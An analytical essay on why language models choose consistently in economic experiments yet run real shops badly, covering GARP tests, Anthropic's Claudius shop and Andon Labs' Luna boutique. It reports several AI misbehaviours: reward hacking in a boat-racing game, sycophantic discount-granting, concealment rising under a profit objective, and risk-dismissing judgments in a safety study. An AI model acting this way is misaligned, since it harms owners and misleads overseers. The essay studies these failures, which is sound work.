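# Stated payoffs in choice experiments and partly stated objectives in AI business agents

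## Background: objectives, payoffs and the contrast between laboratory and shop

Language models often choose consistently in economic experiments, yet agents that run on them have managed real shops badly. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's model GPT-3.5-Turbo chose more consistently than human subjects in small budgeting problems. Two years later, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, did not make money.

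One explanation is that the model gets less information about its objective in the shop than in the experiment. The experimenter gives it a few options and attaches a number to each outcome. The shop agent gets a few sentences of instruction and has to work out what running the shop well means from those, its customers and the circumstances. If this difference matters, the agent lost some of the money because it pursued the wrong objective. Otherwise, it lacked ability, memory or tools, and a better description of the job would not have helped much. The distinction affects the remedy, since an owner can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, but an agent that loses track of what it paid for its stock needs better software or a better model.

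### Terms

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, sending an email, changing a price or consulting its own notes. Engineers call the surrounding tools, memory, procedures and prompts its scaffolding. The scaffolding includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any conversation or task. The system prompt contains whatever the owner thought to write down, such as the job, the opening balance and the address of the storeroom. Customers' messages arrive later, also as text.

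In law and economics, a principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), agency law deals with one human who acts for another in a relationship of trust. It requires loyalty to the principal and punishes human agents who overstep, but it cannot punish software. In a shop, the principal is the owner, and a customer is the other party to a sale. This distinction is less clear for general-purpose assistants. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, counts Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users as principals. A customer messages a shop agent in much the same way as a user messages a chatbot, so a model can easily treat her as a principal. The document warns against equating helpfulness with "pleasing the user", but this does not guarantee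 that a model will behave accordingly when dealing with customers.

A payoff is the number attached to each outcome for the decision-maker in an experiment or simulation, such as the dollars an investment returns. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The experimenter sets the payoffs, whereas an economist usually infers the utility function afterwards from someone's choices. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* sets out the standard economic reading, in which a utility function describes choices and does not require an account of the psychology behind them. Saying that a language model "prefers" or "pursues" something can likewise be read as a claim only about the pattern of its choices.

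The usual test of consistency is GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which checks whether a set of choices could come from maximizing some utility function. Someone who picks A when B is affordable, B when C is affordable, and then C when A would cost less fails the test. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, a study in which women chose among bundles of cookies and milk, explains that a pass means the chooser has a stable goal of some kind, which the researcher must then identify. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the goal is one an owner would want. A shopkeeper who valued customers' savings above the shop's revenue, always at the same rate, could pass without a violation and still bankrupt the business.

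An objective is what an agent is meant to bring about, including how it should trade competing results off against each other. "Make a profit" names a result but doesn't specify how much profit a loyal customer is worth, over what period to count, which laws limit the methods, or whether the agent may hire people or sign contracts. The parts of an objective that the instructions leave out are its unstated terms. A stated objective is one written down precisely enough to rank the available options.

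Contracts normally leave some terms unstated, and economists studied this long before language models existed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's instructions to a contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every state of the world. People routinely cannot write one because they fail to foresee cases, find the drafting too expensive, or care about facts that no court could verify. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, to settle once they know more. For example, "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" is incomplete, since neither party means the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Between people, law and custom fill such gaps with implied terms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025)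 applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

A laboratory experiment can state the payoff for every outcome because its setting is small. With two goods and 100 points to divide between them, the designer can list everything that might happen, which nobody can do for a shop.

### Text, score and wish in one small shop

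We distinguish the text the agent receives, the score an evaluator computes, and what the principal wants. An invented example shows how they can differ.

An agent runs a fridge in an office lobby. It holds 20 cans that cost the shop $1 each and normally sell for $2. On the last day of the month, a group of visitors offers $5 a can for as many as the agent will sell them. If the agent sells them all 20, the regular customers find the fridge empty, some of them switch to the café next door, and the shop loses $120 of profit over the following quarter. If the agent sells ten to the visitors and keeps ten for the regulars, or sells to everybody at the usual price, the shop loses no regular customers.

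| Choice | Profit this month | Profit including the next quarter's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sell all 20 cans to the visitors at $5 | $80 | –$40 |
| Sell 10 to the visitors at $5, 10 to regulars at $2 | $50 | $50 |
| Sell all 20 at the usual $2 | $20 | $20 |

If the system prompt reads "generate profits", all three choices comply, because each makes a profit this month, and the prompt doesn't specify which is best. If the evaluator records the balance on the last day of the month, the first choice easily scores highest. An owner who wants a business that lasts would prefer the second. An owner who put the fridge in the lobby as a courtesy to guests might well prefer the third, and would be annoyed to learn that the agent had charged them $5. An observer who sees only that the agent earned $20 when it could have earned $80 may therefore be wrong to call it incompetent.

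Making the text more precise doesn't automatically help. "Maximize the balance at the end of the month" ranks all the options, so it counts as a stated objective, but it leads the agent to the choice that loses the owner $40. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points. The system found that it could score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. The instruction and the score agreed perfectly, but neither included finishing the race.

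The stated objective and the owners' purpose can also differ in a real shop. In spring 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real settings, opened a boutique in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent built on a Claude model. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna's only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, though the founders did not expect the business to be lucrative. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes their purpose as a stress test of what Luna can and cannot handle, rather than a pursuit of retail margins. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. The shop clearly failed to meet its stated objective, but it is much less clear that it failed to serve the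 purpose of founders who wanted to learn where such an agent breaks down.

Luna had also approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Entrepreneur describes this as the behavior of a lenient boss, and separately calls the agent indifferent to its core mandate of turning a profit. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, took the experiment as proof that businesses shouldn't give AI full control, but he found it promising that the agent prioritized employees' well-being. Neither account of the instructions mentions how much profit a contented employee was worth, so it is hard to tell how much of the leniency was a mistake about retail and how much came from a concern for employees that the owners partly shared.

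In these cases, the shop agents received a more explicit goal than the laboratory model did, contrary to the common simplification that only the laboratory provides one. Luna's owners told it to make a profit. The office shop's system prompt told the agent to "generate profits" and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt in the 2023 budgeting experiment attached payoffs to the options but asked only for "solutions that you like most". The shops' instructions mostly leave out the terms of the goal, such as the payoff of each option.

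### The hypothesis

When an agent achieves less for its principal than a competent manager would with the same resources, part of the shortfall may be an objective gap, meaning that the agent pursues something other than what its principal wants. The rest is a skill gap, which remains even when the agent knows the objective. The hypothesis is that the objective gap is large enough to matter in the shops that did badly, and that unstated terms of the objective are a main cause of it.

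A little notation makes this testable. Measure everything by the principal's own standard, such as profit over the quarter in the lobby example. Let V* be what the competent manager achieves, V_loose what the agent achieves under the instructions as the owner first wrote them, and V_full what the same agent achieves, with the same tools and customers, once the instructions spell out the missing terms. Then

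V* – V_loose = (V_full – V_loose) + (V* – V_full).

The extra money the agent makes under the full instruction, compared with the loose one, estimates the objective gap. The amount by which it still falls short of the manager estimates the skill gap. If the manager makes $50 and the agent makes $20 under the loose instruction and $40 under the full one, then $20 of the $30 shortfall came from the objective and $10 from skill.

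The estimate can err in both directions. A fuller instruction may convey know-how as well as the objective. "Never sell below cost" reflects what the owner wants, but "look up what you paid before you quote a price" teaches shopkeeping, and any gain from it belongs to skill. The opposite error arises when the agent has been given the full objective and its choices still favour something else. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made its shopkeeper far too willing to grant customers' requests, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's report on the shop's second phase, likened its decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, the loss belongs to the objective gap even where the instructions were complete, and V_full will not capture it. An agent may also grant a discount because the rule against discounts is no longer in its memory,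 which is a failure of skill, though the shop's accounts would show the same loss.

The cleanest way to test whether the wording of an objective affects a model's judgment is to change only that wording and keep the model, tools and situation fixed. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) did this with eight models acting as a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. Each model read a company document containing an ambiguous safety warning, and only one paragraph of the system prompt varied. When that paragraph made profitability the primary objective, judgments that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points, and recommendations to take the matter to the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The paragraph did not say how much risk of injury a given profit would justify, so the models supplied that weight themselves. When the signal was unambiguous, such as an immediate fire-safety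 violation, every model escalated whatever the paragraph said, as one would expect if the wording of an objective affects decisions mainly where the options involve a real trade-off. The experiment shows that objective text changes judgment, but it does not show whether the company would have been better or worse off, so the size of any objective gap remains unknown.

The change in behaviour must also be in the direction the objective favours. In a follow-up with four models, So found that a bare profit objective raised risk-dismissing judgments by 8.3 points, while a safety objective of equal force raised them by a negligible 0.6. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a case where behaviour did not follow the objective. The researchers gave a persona the objective "maximise quarterly returns" and varied whether concealment preserved its gains or forfeited them.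 A model that followed the objective should have concealed less once concealment cost money. Instead the persona raised concealment in both conditions, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, because their checks on whether the models had taken in the payoffs fell below standard in these same conditions. Even so, the result is a good reason to be wary of any experiment that credits the objective just because behaviour changed when the prompt was rewritten.

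For the shops, the hypothesis gains support if fuller terms, with everything else fixed, improve results by the principal's measure, and if the gains come mainly in decisions that involve trade-offs, such as discounts, refunds and staff leave. It loses support if fuller terms change little, or if better memory and tools close most of the shortfall under the original wording. It also loses support if agents in a simulation with one clearly stated number to maximize fail in the same ways as agents in live shops, since no missing term could explain those failures. The office shop's recovery cannot settle the question, because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools together between the first and second phases, and any of them could have improved the results.

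## How choice experiments supply an objective

People in economics experiments have motives of their own, such as finishing early or impressing the professor, and most of these don't help an economist test a theory about buyers. Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the standard solution, induced value theory. The experimenter creates the preference she wants to study by paying subjects according to a rule they know in advance. Suppose a buyer can redeem her first token for $5 and her second for $3. If tokens sell for $4, the experimenter knows in advance that the buyer should buy exactly one. The tokens can be worthless in themselves, as long as the buyer prefers more money to less and cares more about the money than about getting home early. Smith remarked that a subject without the right to claim the money has no more motive to buy than an investor in Chrysler who had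 no claim to the company's earnings.

Because researchers cannot pay a language model, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* that the feasible substitute is to tell it to maximize its hypothetical payoffs. They reviewed twelve published experiments on models and found that four described an imaginary payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. They also ran a budgeting task with and without the imaginary payment, and the consistency of four models' choices barely changed. Raising the imaginary stakes made one of the models, a small Qwen model, less consistent.

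They suggest that models have little need for incentives because incentives exist to stop people from answering untruthfully, which a model has less reason to do. But in Smith's theory, payment also determines what the subject is trying to get. If a model without a payment rule steadily pursues some other goal, its consistency score will not change, so we cannot tell from the score whether the imaginary money influenced the model's choices.

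Some researchers attach a real consequence to the choice instead. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the one it picked. The experiment supplies no payoff, so any pattern in a model's choices comes from the model.

### One investment, four instructions

In one round of the investment task that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the subject divides 100 points between asset A, which returns $0.80 a point, and asset B, which returns $0.20 a point. Only one asset pays out, and each has a 50% chance of being the one that does. Putting everything into A gives an even chance of $80 or nothing, while putting 20 points into A and 80 into B gives $16 for certain. An experimenter can attach an objective to this round in four ways.

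The experimenter can state the payoff and instruct the model to maximize it. If she asks for the highest expected number of dollars, all 100 points belong in A, for an expected $40, and any other answer is a mistake. The word "expected" is needed because "Maximize your payoff" does not determine whether an even chance of $80 is better than a sure $16. A prompt can therefore mention both a payoff and maximizing without fully stating an objective.

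She can also state the payoff and ask only for the allocation the model likes best. Neither answer is now wrong, and the model has to bring its own attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this default in twelve models, asking each to pick the portfolio it preferred from pairs that differed in expected return and standard deviation. They describe a model's choices with the formula

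V = μ – βR,

where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the expected return, and β measures the dislike of risk. Every model had a positive β, so all of them were risk averse, but the estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011.

A difference of that size changes decisions. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The riskier one offers 7 points more return and 1,244 more of R, so a model should choose it if its β is below 7/1,244, or about 0.0056. The estimated β is 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.005 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so given the same instruction, GPT-4o would lean towards the safer portfolio and Sonnet narrowly towards the riskier one. An owner who writes "invest this sensibly" therefore leaves the choice of β to the company that made the model.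 The estimates are for models that answer immediately with a single letter, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the same attitude to risk holds when a model reasons at length first.

A third possibility is to put a preference into the prompt. If the experimenter tells the model to act for a retiree who cannot accept any uncertainty, the sure $16 becomes the right answer. Most such prompts are vaguer. Wang, Yao and colleagues gave their models personas that varied by sex, age, education, ethnicity or occupation and had them play games such as dividing money with a stranger. The persona significantly changed the decision in 35.7% of the comparisons, and occupations did so more often than other traits. A persona like "mathematician" evidently implies some preference, but the experimenter doesn't know which one until she sees the results.

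Examples can also convey a preference. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) simulated decision makers with known attitudes to risk and disappointment, showed a model their past choices, and asked it to recommend options in new problems. The model reliably learned the preferences of some types of decision maker and persistently failed on others. Buchanan and Foster instead retrained a small Llama model towards a β of 0.0045, and its choices on new portfolios implied 0.00456. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to what Smith did with money, because the experimenter picks the preference and can check that the subject has it. The method worked for one trade-off, which the researchers could write as a formula, in one kind of problem.

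In the remaining approach, the experimenter supplies no utility function. She changes the returns from round to round and uses the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to check whether the answers are consistent with one another, rather than grading each answer. Chen and colleagues used this approach and let the model choose how to weigh the payoffs.

### GARP and the efficiency index

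The consistency test starts from the idea that a purchase reveals something about the alternatives. If a shopper spends $100 on one basket when another would have cost her $80, she has revealed that she prefers the first basket. To write this generally, let the subject choose the bundle xⁱ at prices pⁱ, and let pⁱ·x mean the cost of a bundle x at those prices. The choice of xⁱ directly reveals a preference over xʲ when

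pⁱ·xʲ ≤ pⁱ·xⁱ,

and a strict preference when the inequality is strict. Preferences can also run through a chain of several choices. GARP requires that whenever such a chain leads from xⁱ to xʲ, the choice of xʲ does not reveal a strict preference over xⁱ. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat says that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function could have generated them.

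Most people break the axiom somewhere if the experiment is long enough. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports that only 20 of 154 human subjects satisfied it over 50 budgets. Researchers therefore need to know how badly someone failed, and Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures this by how far every budget must shrink before the contradictions disappear. For a number e between 0 and 1, xⁱ counts as preferred to xʲ only if xʲ would have cost no more than e times what the subject spent on xⁱ. The index is the largest e at which no violation remains, so a score of 1 means perfect consistency.

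A subject has 100 points to spend in each of two rounds. In round one, the prices of goods A and B are (1, 2), and the subject picks 20 units of A and 40 of B, which costs 20 + 80 = 100. In round two, the prices are (2, 1), and the subject picks 40 of A and 20 of B, which costs 80 + 20 = 100. In each round, the bundle chosen in the other round would have cost 40 + 40 = 80. Each choice therefore reveals a strict preference for the chosen bundle over the other, and together the two choices violate GARP. If we shrink both budgets to 80% of what the subject spent, the rejected bundle uses up the whole budget each time, so neither preference is strict and the violation disappears. The index is therefore 0.80.

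In the investment task, prices of (1, 2) correspond to returns of $1 a point on A and $0.50 a point on B. If the two assets are equally likely to pay, both of the subject's bundles give an even chance of $20 or $40. In each round the subject spent 100 points on this gamble, putting 80 into the asset with the lower return, when it could have bought the same gamble for a total of 80 points. An index of 0.80 means that the subject wasted a fifth of its budget, whatever single goal it might have had.

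### GPT-3.5 and the hundred points

Chen and colleagues ran the test in 2023 on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of the 25 rounds in a run, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn rates of exchange. The test covered four domains. For risk, the goods were the two assets just described, and for time they were money today and money in a month. For social preferences, they were money for the decision maker and money for an anonymous stranger, and for food they were meat and tomatoes. With 100 runs in each domain, the model made 10,000 allocations.

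In the system prompt, the researchers asked the model for the solutions it liked most and told it to act as a human decision maker. They also told it to answer in every round and warned that they would assume a random choice if it did not. They added this because the model sometimes replied that an AI could not make decisions of its own. A further message described the task. Before the real rounds, the researchers tested whether the model understood it, for instance by asking what 90 points in A and 10 in B would return, and the model passed every test.

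A representative sample of 347 Americans also took the test, with nearly the same wording. Each received $6, and one in thirty won a bonus based on one of their decisions, chosen at random. For food, however, the bonus was $50 whatever the winner had chosen, so the human subjects, like the model, had only the description to guide their choices.

The first two columns below give the average efficiency index under the standard wording. The other two give the model's results when the researchers presented the same choices differently.

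| Domain | GPT-3.5 | Human subjects | GPT-3.5, prices quoted the other way round | GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Under the standard wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain contained no GARP violation. Passing by chance was unlikely, since 99.9% of simulated subjects who allocated their points at random violated GARP. The model also bought less of whatever became more expensive, and did so more reliably than the human subjects.

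The researchers then quoted the same prices the other way round, so that 1 point returning $0.80 became 1.25 points returning $1. The budget was identical, but the model's consistency scores fell sharply, and in the social domain they fell below the invented subject's 0.80. The model's tendency to buy less of the more expensive good almost vanished for risk and reversed for social preferences. The model also became less consistent when it had to choose from a list of eleven allocations instead of naming its own. Both changes made people less consistent too, but by less. Chen and colleagues conjecture that phrases such as "50-50 split" and "all or nothing" are common in the model's training text and that the model falls back on them when a question looks unfamiliar.

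Their estimates of the model's preferences suggest that something similar may have been happening even where it scored well. They fitted utility functions that amount to

U = αx₁^ρ + (1 – α)x₂^ρ,

where α is the weight on the first good (in the risk domain, on the better outcome) and ρ describes how readily the subject swaps one good for the other. For the human subjects, α ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and ρ from 0.33 to 0.98 across the four domains. For GPT-3.5, α stayed between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ between 0.47 and 0.52. It chose between meat and tomatoes in much the same way as it chose between its own income and a stranger's.

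When α and ρ are both exactly one half, the formula divides the points in proportion to the returns. With returns of $0.80 and $0.20, that means 80 points and 20 points. GPT-3.5 gave this answer to one of the practice questions about sharing money with a stranger. A subject who follows this rule gets a perfect efficiency index in every domain without having any view about risk, patience, strangers or food. That GPT-3.5 followed the rule is an inference from the estimates. Chen and colleagues do not report it, and the model's other practice answers fit the rule less neatly. But it would explain how the model could score so well and then do worse when the same returns appeared in another form.

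### What newer models do

Larger models released since GPT-3.5 score at or near the maximum on this version of the test. In 2025, Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the risk and social tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o scored 1.000 for risk and 0.994 for social preferences, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000 and 0.999. Llama scored 0.953 and 0.968, and Qwen scored 0.980 and 0.994. Average human scores in comparable experiments range from 0.86 to 0.98.

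The two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, no longer had the weakness with listed options. Their scores did not change when they chose among 21 allocations, whereas Llama's risk score fell to 0.853 and Qwen's to 0.902. The small models also did much worse when they had to answer all 25 rounds in one reply instead of one at a time, with Qwen's risk score falling from 0.980 to 0.739. The main comparisons did not repeat the reversed price quotation, the change that had damaged GPT-3.5's social choices most.

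Newer tests find that models' choices still depend on features of a question that should be irrelevant. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, every model picked a portfolio that was better on both return and risk, and contradictory rankings were rare. But many models favoured one answer label when the two portfolios were identical. More seriously, adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the others changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. GPT-4o scored only 0.301 out of 1 on that check and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.503. The ranking usually stayed the same, so the effect should matter only in close calls, which may be common for an agent that has to decide whether a $2 discount is worth it.

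Wang, Lobanova and colleagues extended the evidence to more recent models, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to choices without prices. They measured inconsistency as the probability that three options form a cycle, where a model picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. For questions taken mostly from Quora, cycles became rarer as models became more capable, with a correlation of –0.67. For tasks from paid occupations, this trend nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded models that chose mostly by position on the page.

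Role prompts may also change the results. None of the personas that Wang, Yao and colleagues tried reduced any model's consistency on the budgeting task, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen in which specialist roles such as "biotechnology expert" cut GARP compliance substantially. *Revealed Rationality* also accepts that Chen and colleagues' test was demanding enough for its purpose, but notes that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. It suggests that training models to satisfy GARP may make more difference in richer settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from this literature that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. A score from one test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a shop, where the prompt gives it a role and nobody standardizes the wording of requests.

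### What a perfect score leaves open

A model could choose with perfect consistency everywhere and still pursue the wrong goal, like the shopkeeper mentioned earlier who put customers' savings first. The worked example shows what this might cost an owner. The prices and the 100 points stay the same, but good A is now dollars of profit for a shop's owner, and good B is dollars of savings for its customers. The points represent the surplus available to share out on each of two days, which three shopkeepers divide differently.

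| Shopkeeper | Day 1: profit, savings | Day 2: profit, savings | Efficiency index | Owner's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything to customers | $0, $50 | $0, $100 | 1.00 | $0 |
| Makes the contradictory choices from the example | $20, $40 | $40, $20 | 0.80 | $60 |
| Keeps everything for the owner | $100, $0 | $50, $0 | 1.00 | $150 |

The generous shopkeeper satisfies GARP perfectly. On day 2 it could have chosen its day 1 bundle but took a better one, and on day 1 the day 2 bundle was unavailable, so its choices never contradict each other. Its goal is to save customers as much money as possible, and it does so without error, but the owner earns nothing. She would earn more with the muddled shopkeeper, who wastes a fifth of the surplus but brings in $60.

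GPT-3.5 faced almost the same question in the social domain of Chen and colleagues' experiment. It was not purely altruistic, but it was much more generous than the human subjects. Its weight on its own payoff was 0.512, against 0.735 for people. If a point returned the same amount to both sides, these estimates imply that the model would keep about 52 points out of 100 and people would keep about 82. The model's score was also higher, at 0.997 against 0.967 for people. Neither division is irrational, but an owner who used the model to run a shop would care far more about the difference between 52 and 82 than about the difference between the two scores. The 52 is not a forecast of how a shop agent behaves, because the prompt asked the model to divide its own money and a shopkeeper divides someone else's.

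Wang, Lobanova and colleagues show that coherent preferences in recent models can also conflict with what a user wants. Most of their models avoided tedious work, choosing the shorter version of a sorting or conversion task more often than the shorter version of a creative one. Among occupational tasks, models tended to rank retail, real estate and finance near the bottom. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated penalty was 310 Elo points, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. This does not show that the same aversion leads shop agents to grant discounts they should refuse, although refusing a discount is also unwelcome honesty. The experiment measured which question a model would rather answer, and a shop agent cannot easily skip a customer.

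### What else the laboratory fixes

An experimenter provides more than the objective. In Smith's account of induced value theory, the instructions also define what subjects have a right to do and the institution in which they decide. Chen and colleagues' prompts do this implicitly, so if a model does worse in a shop than in their experiment, the cause could be a difference in rights or institution rather than in the objective.

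The model's only options were ways to split 100 points between two goods, and the prompt gave the true rate of return for each. The model did not have to find out what a good cost or think of an unlisted alternative, so it could not make the mistake of a manager who never considers changing supplier.

The horizon and end point were also fixed. A run lasted 25 rounds, and each round began with a fresh 100 points, so a poor choice in one round did not reduce the budget for the next. Unspent points had no later use. The model could not go bankrupt, run out of stock or damage its reputation, and it did not have to decide how much to sacrifice today for next quarter. Even in the time domain, where the model weighed money now against money later, the delay was exactly one month.

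Some choice experiments also leave mistakes out of their data. Chen and colleagues excluded runs in which the model declined to answer, and Wang, Yao and colleagues discarded invalid answers and kept going until they had 25 valid ones. This makes sense for measuring preferences, but it means that the efficiency index covers only the cases in which the model answered in the required format. A shop agent's mistakes can't be discarded in this way, because an email to a supplier who doesn't exist still uses up a turn.

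Finally, nobody argues with the model. In the social domain, the model was told in its prompt that it would face a new anonymous partner in every round and get no feedback between rounds. The partner received whatever the model allocated and could not ask for more, claim to be a regular customer or mention that someone else had got a better deal.

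## What a live business agent is told and what is left out

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent, which they nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs had already published Vending-Bench, a test in which models manage a simulated vending business. The office shop was a small refrigerator with some stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, which involved much more than dividing 100 points in a choice experiment.

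Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also keep notes, for example on its cash flow, because the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. It emailed wholesalers and the people who restocked the fridge, and both kinds of email went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesalers without telling Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, who started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it.

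### The prompt, clause by clause

Anthropic published an eight-item excerpt of the system prompt, which begins "You are the owner of a vending machine." Claudius is therefore told that the shop's money is its own, as the money was in GPT-3.5's budgeting task. An owner has no boss and can give away stock to anyone. The real principals were Anthropic and Andon Labs, but Anthropic is never mentioned in the excerpt. Andon Labs is described as hired help, "kind humans" who restock the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free.

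The same item sets the task, which is to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Popularity is a means to profit here, but the two can conflict, since the quickest way to make a product popular is to sell it too cheaply. The prompt doesn't discuss this. The warning that follows, "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0", rules out a negative balance but doesn't specify how close to zero the agent may go. An agent with $1,000 could spend $990 on one order of novelty goods without breaking the rule.

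Four of the remaining items give the opening balance, the agent's name and email address, and the locations of the storeroom and the machine. Another gives the capacity as about 10 products per slot and about 30 of each product in storage, with an instruction not to order "excessively" more. The last item, "Be concise when you communicate with others", is the only guidance in the excerpt on how to treat customers.

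Anthropic mentions telling Claudius that it could sell more unusual things than office snacks and drinks, but the excerpt doesn't include this instruction. Other unpublished instructions may therefore have covered some of the gaps described below.

### The owner's objective in symbols

Suppose the owner had tried to write down everything she wanted. One way to do it is to add up the weekly profits, add the other things she values, subtract something for risk, and set limits:

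W = (π₁ + δπ₂ + δ²π₃ + … up to week T) + gG + sS – rR,

subject to B ≥ 0 at all times and to the agent taking only permitted actions, which form a set A.

| Symbol | Meaning | What the published prompt supplies |
|---|---|---|
| π | Profit in each week | Names it as the task, with no rule for valuing unsold stock |
| T | Number of weeks that count | Nothing |
| δ | Value today of a dollar earned a week later | Nothing |
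| G and g | Customers' goodwill, and what it is worth to the owner beyond the sales it brings | Nothing |
| S and s | The staff's amusement, and what it is worth to the owner | Nothing |
| R and r | Risk, and how much expected profit the owner would give up to avoid it | Nothing short of bankruptcy |
| B ≥ 0 | The balance must not fall below zero | States it |
| A | Permitted goods, discounts and contracts, and whose orders count | Rough order sizes only |

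The formula needs no separate symbol for when a discount is justified, because the other symbols determine that. Suppose a $10 discount turns an occasional customer into a regular who brings in an extra $1 of profit a week, and take δ as 1. The discount loses $6 over a four-week experiment and gains $16 over half a year. If the owner counts only the four weeks but would happily pay $7 for a contented colleague, the discount comes out $1 ahead. Even an excellent retailer couldn't decide whether to grant it without knowing T and g. The agent would also need to know that the customer will come back, which is a fact about the customer that a better statement of the objective could not provide.

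Anthropic's own review of the shop shows why the amusement term belongs. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a fashion for "specialty metal items". Anthropic lists the response to this fashion among the things Claudius did well, as an example of adapting to users, but also reports that the cubes caused the shop's steepest loss. It criticizes the pricing and praises Claudius for listening to customers, so besides the balance, the reviewers valued something the prompt did not mention.

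The agent may still have had an answer where the table has a blank. The excerpt lists no forbidden goods, yet Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on producing harmful substances. Those limits must have come from its training or from unpublished instructions.

### Sorting the failures

An unstated term can explain a failure only if the agent's action would be right under some reasonable assumption about that term. The agent must also have known roughly what the action would cost. Otherwise, we can infer little from the action about what the agent was trying to achieve.

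The discounts are the best candidates. Customers talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An owner who kept the fridge as a perk for colleagues would have a high g or s and might approve of much of this.

She might even approve of the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, which one employee questioned because "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". For an owner who wants profit, the discount is a price cut for nearly every customer. On a drink that costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, it reduces the margin from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop has to sell four times as many to earn the same profit.

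The missing weight might explain why Claudius first offered the discount, but it does not explain why the discount came back. Claudius told the employee that he had made "an excellent point", and after more discussion it announced a plan to abolish the codes. Within days it was offering them again. Neither the customers nor the costs had changed, so if goodwill was worth enough to justify the discount at the start, it still was when Claudius decided to abolish it. No fixed value of g justifies all three decisions. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in this phase, and an agent that had lost track of its own plan would behave in the same way, as would one that agreed with whoever had written to it last.

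Claudius rarely raised prices, which is also consistent with an unstated term in its objective. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it put a citrus fruit up from $2.50 to $2.95. Anthropic counts rarely raising prices as poor management, and it probably was for a shop meant to make a profit. But plenty of owners would rather not charge their colleagues 18% more for a fruit because it is popular, and the prompt didn't specify which kind of owner Claudius had.

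The metal cubes are harder to interpret. Claudius quoted prices for them without doing any research, and some were below cost. If it had known that a cube cost $100 and sold it for $80 with no prospect of further business, the sale would show that it valued a dollar in the customer's pocket at least as much as a dollar of profit. But unlike the models in the budgeting experiments, which knew the return on every option, Claudius had not looked up the cost, so its below-cost prices don't show how it weighed the customer's money against profit.

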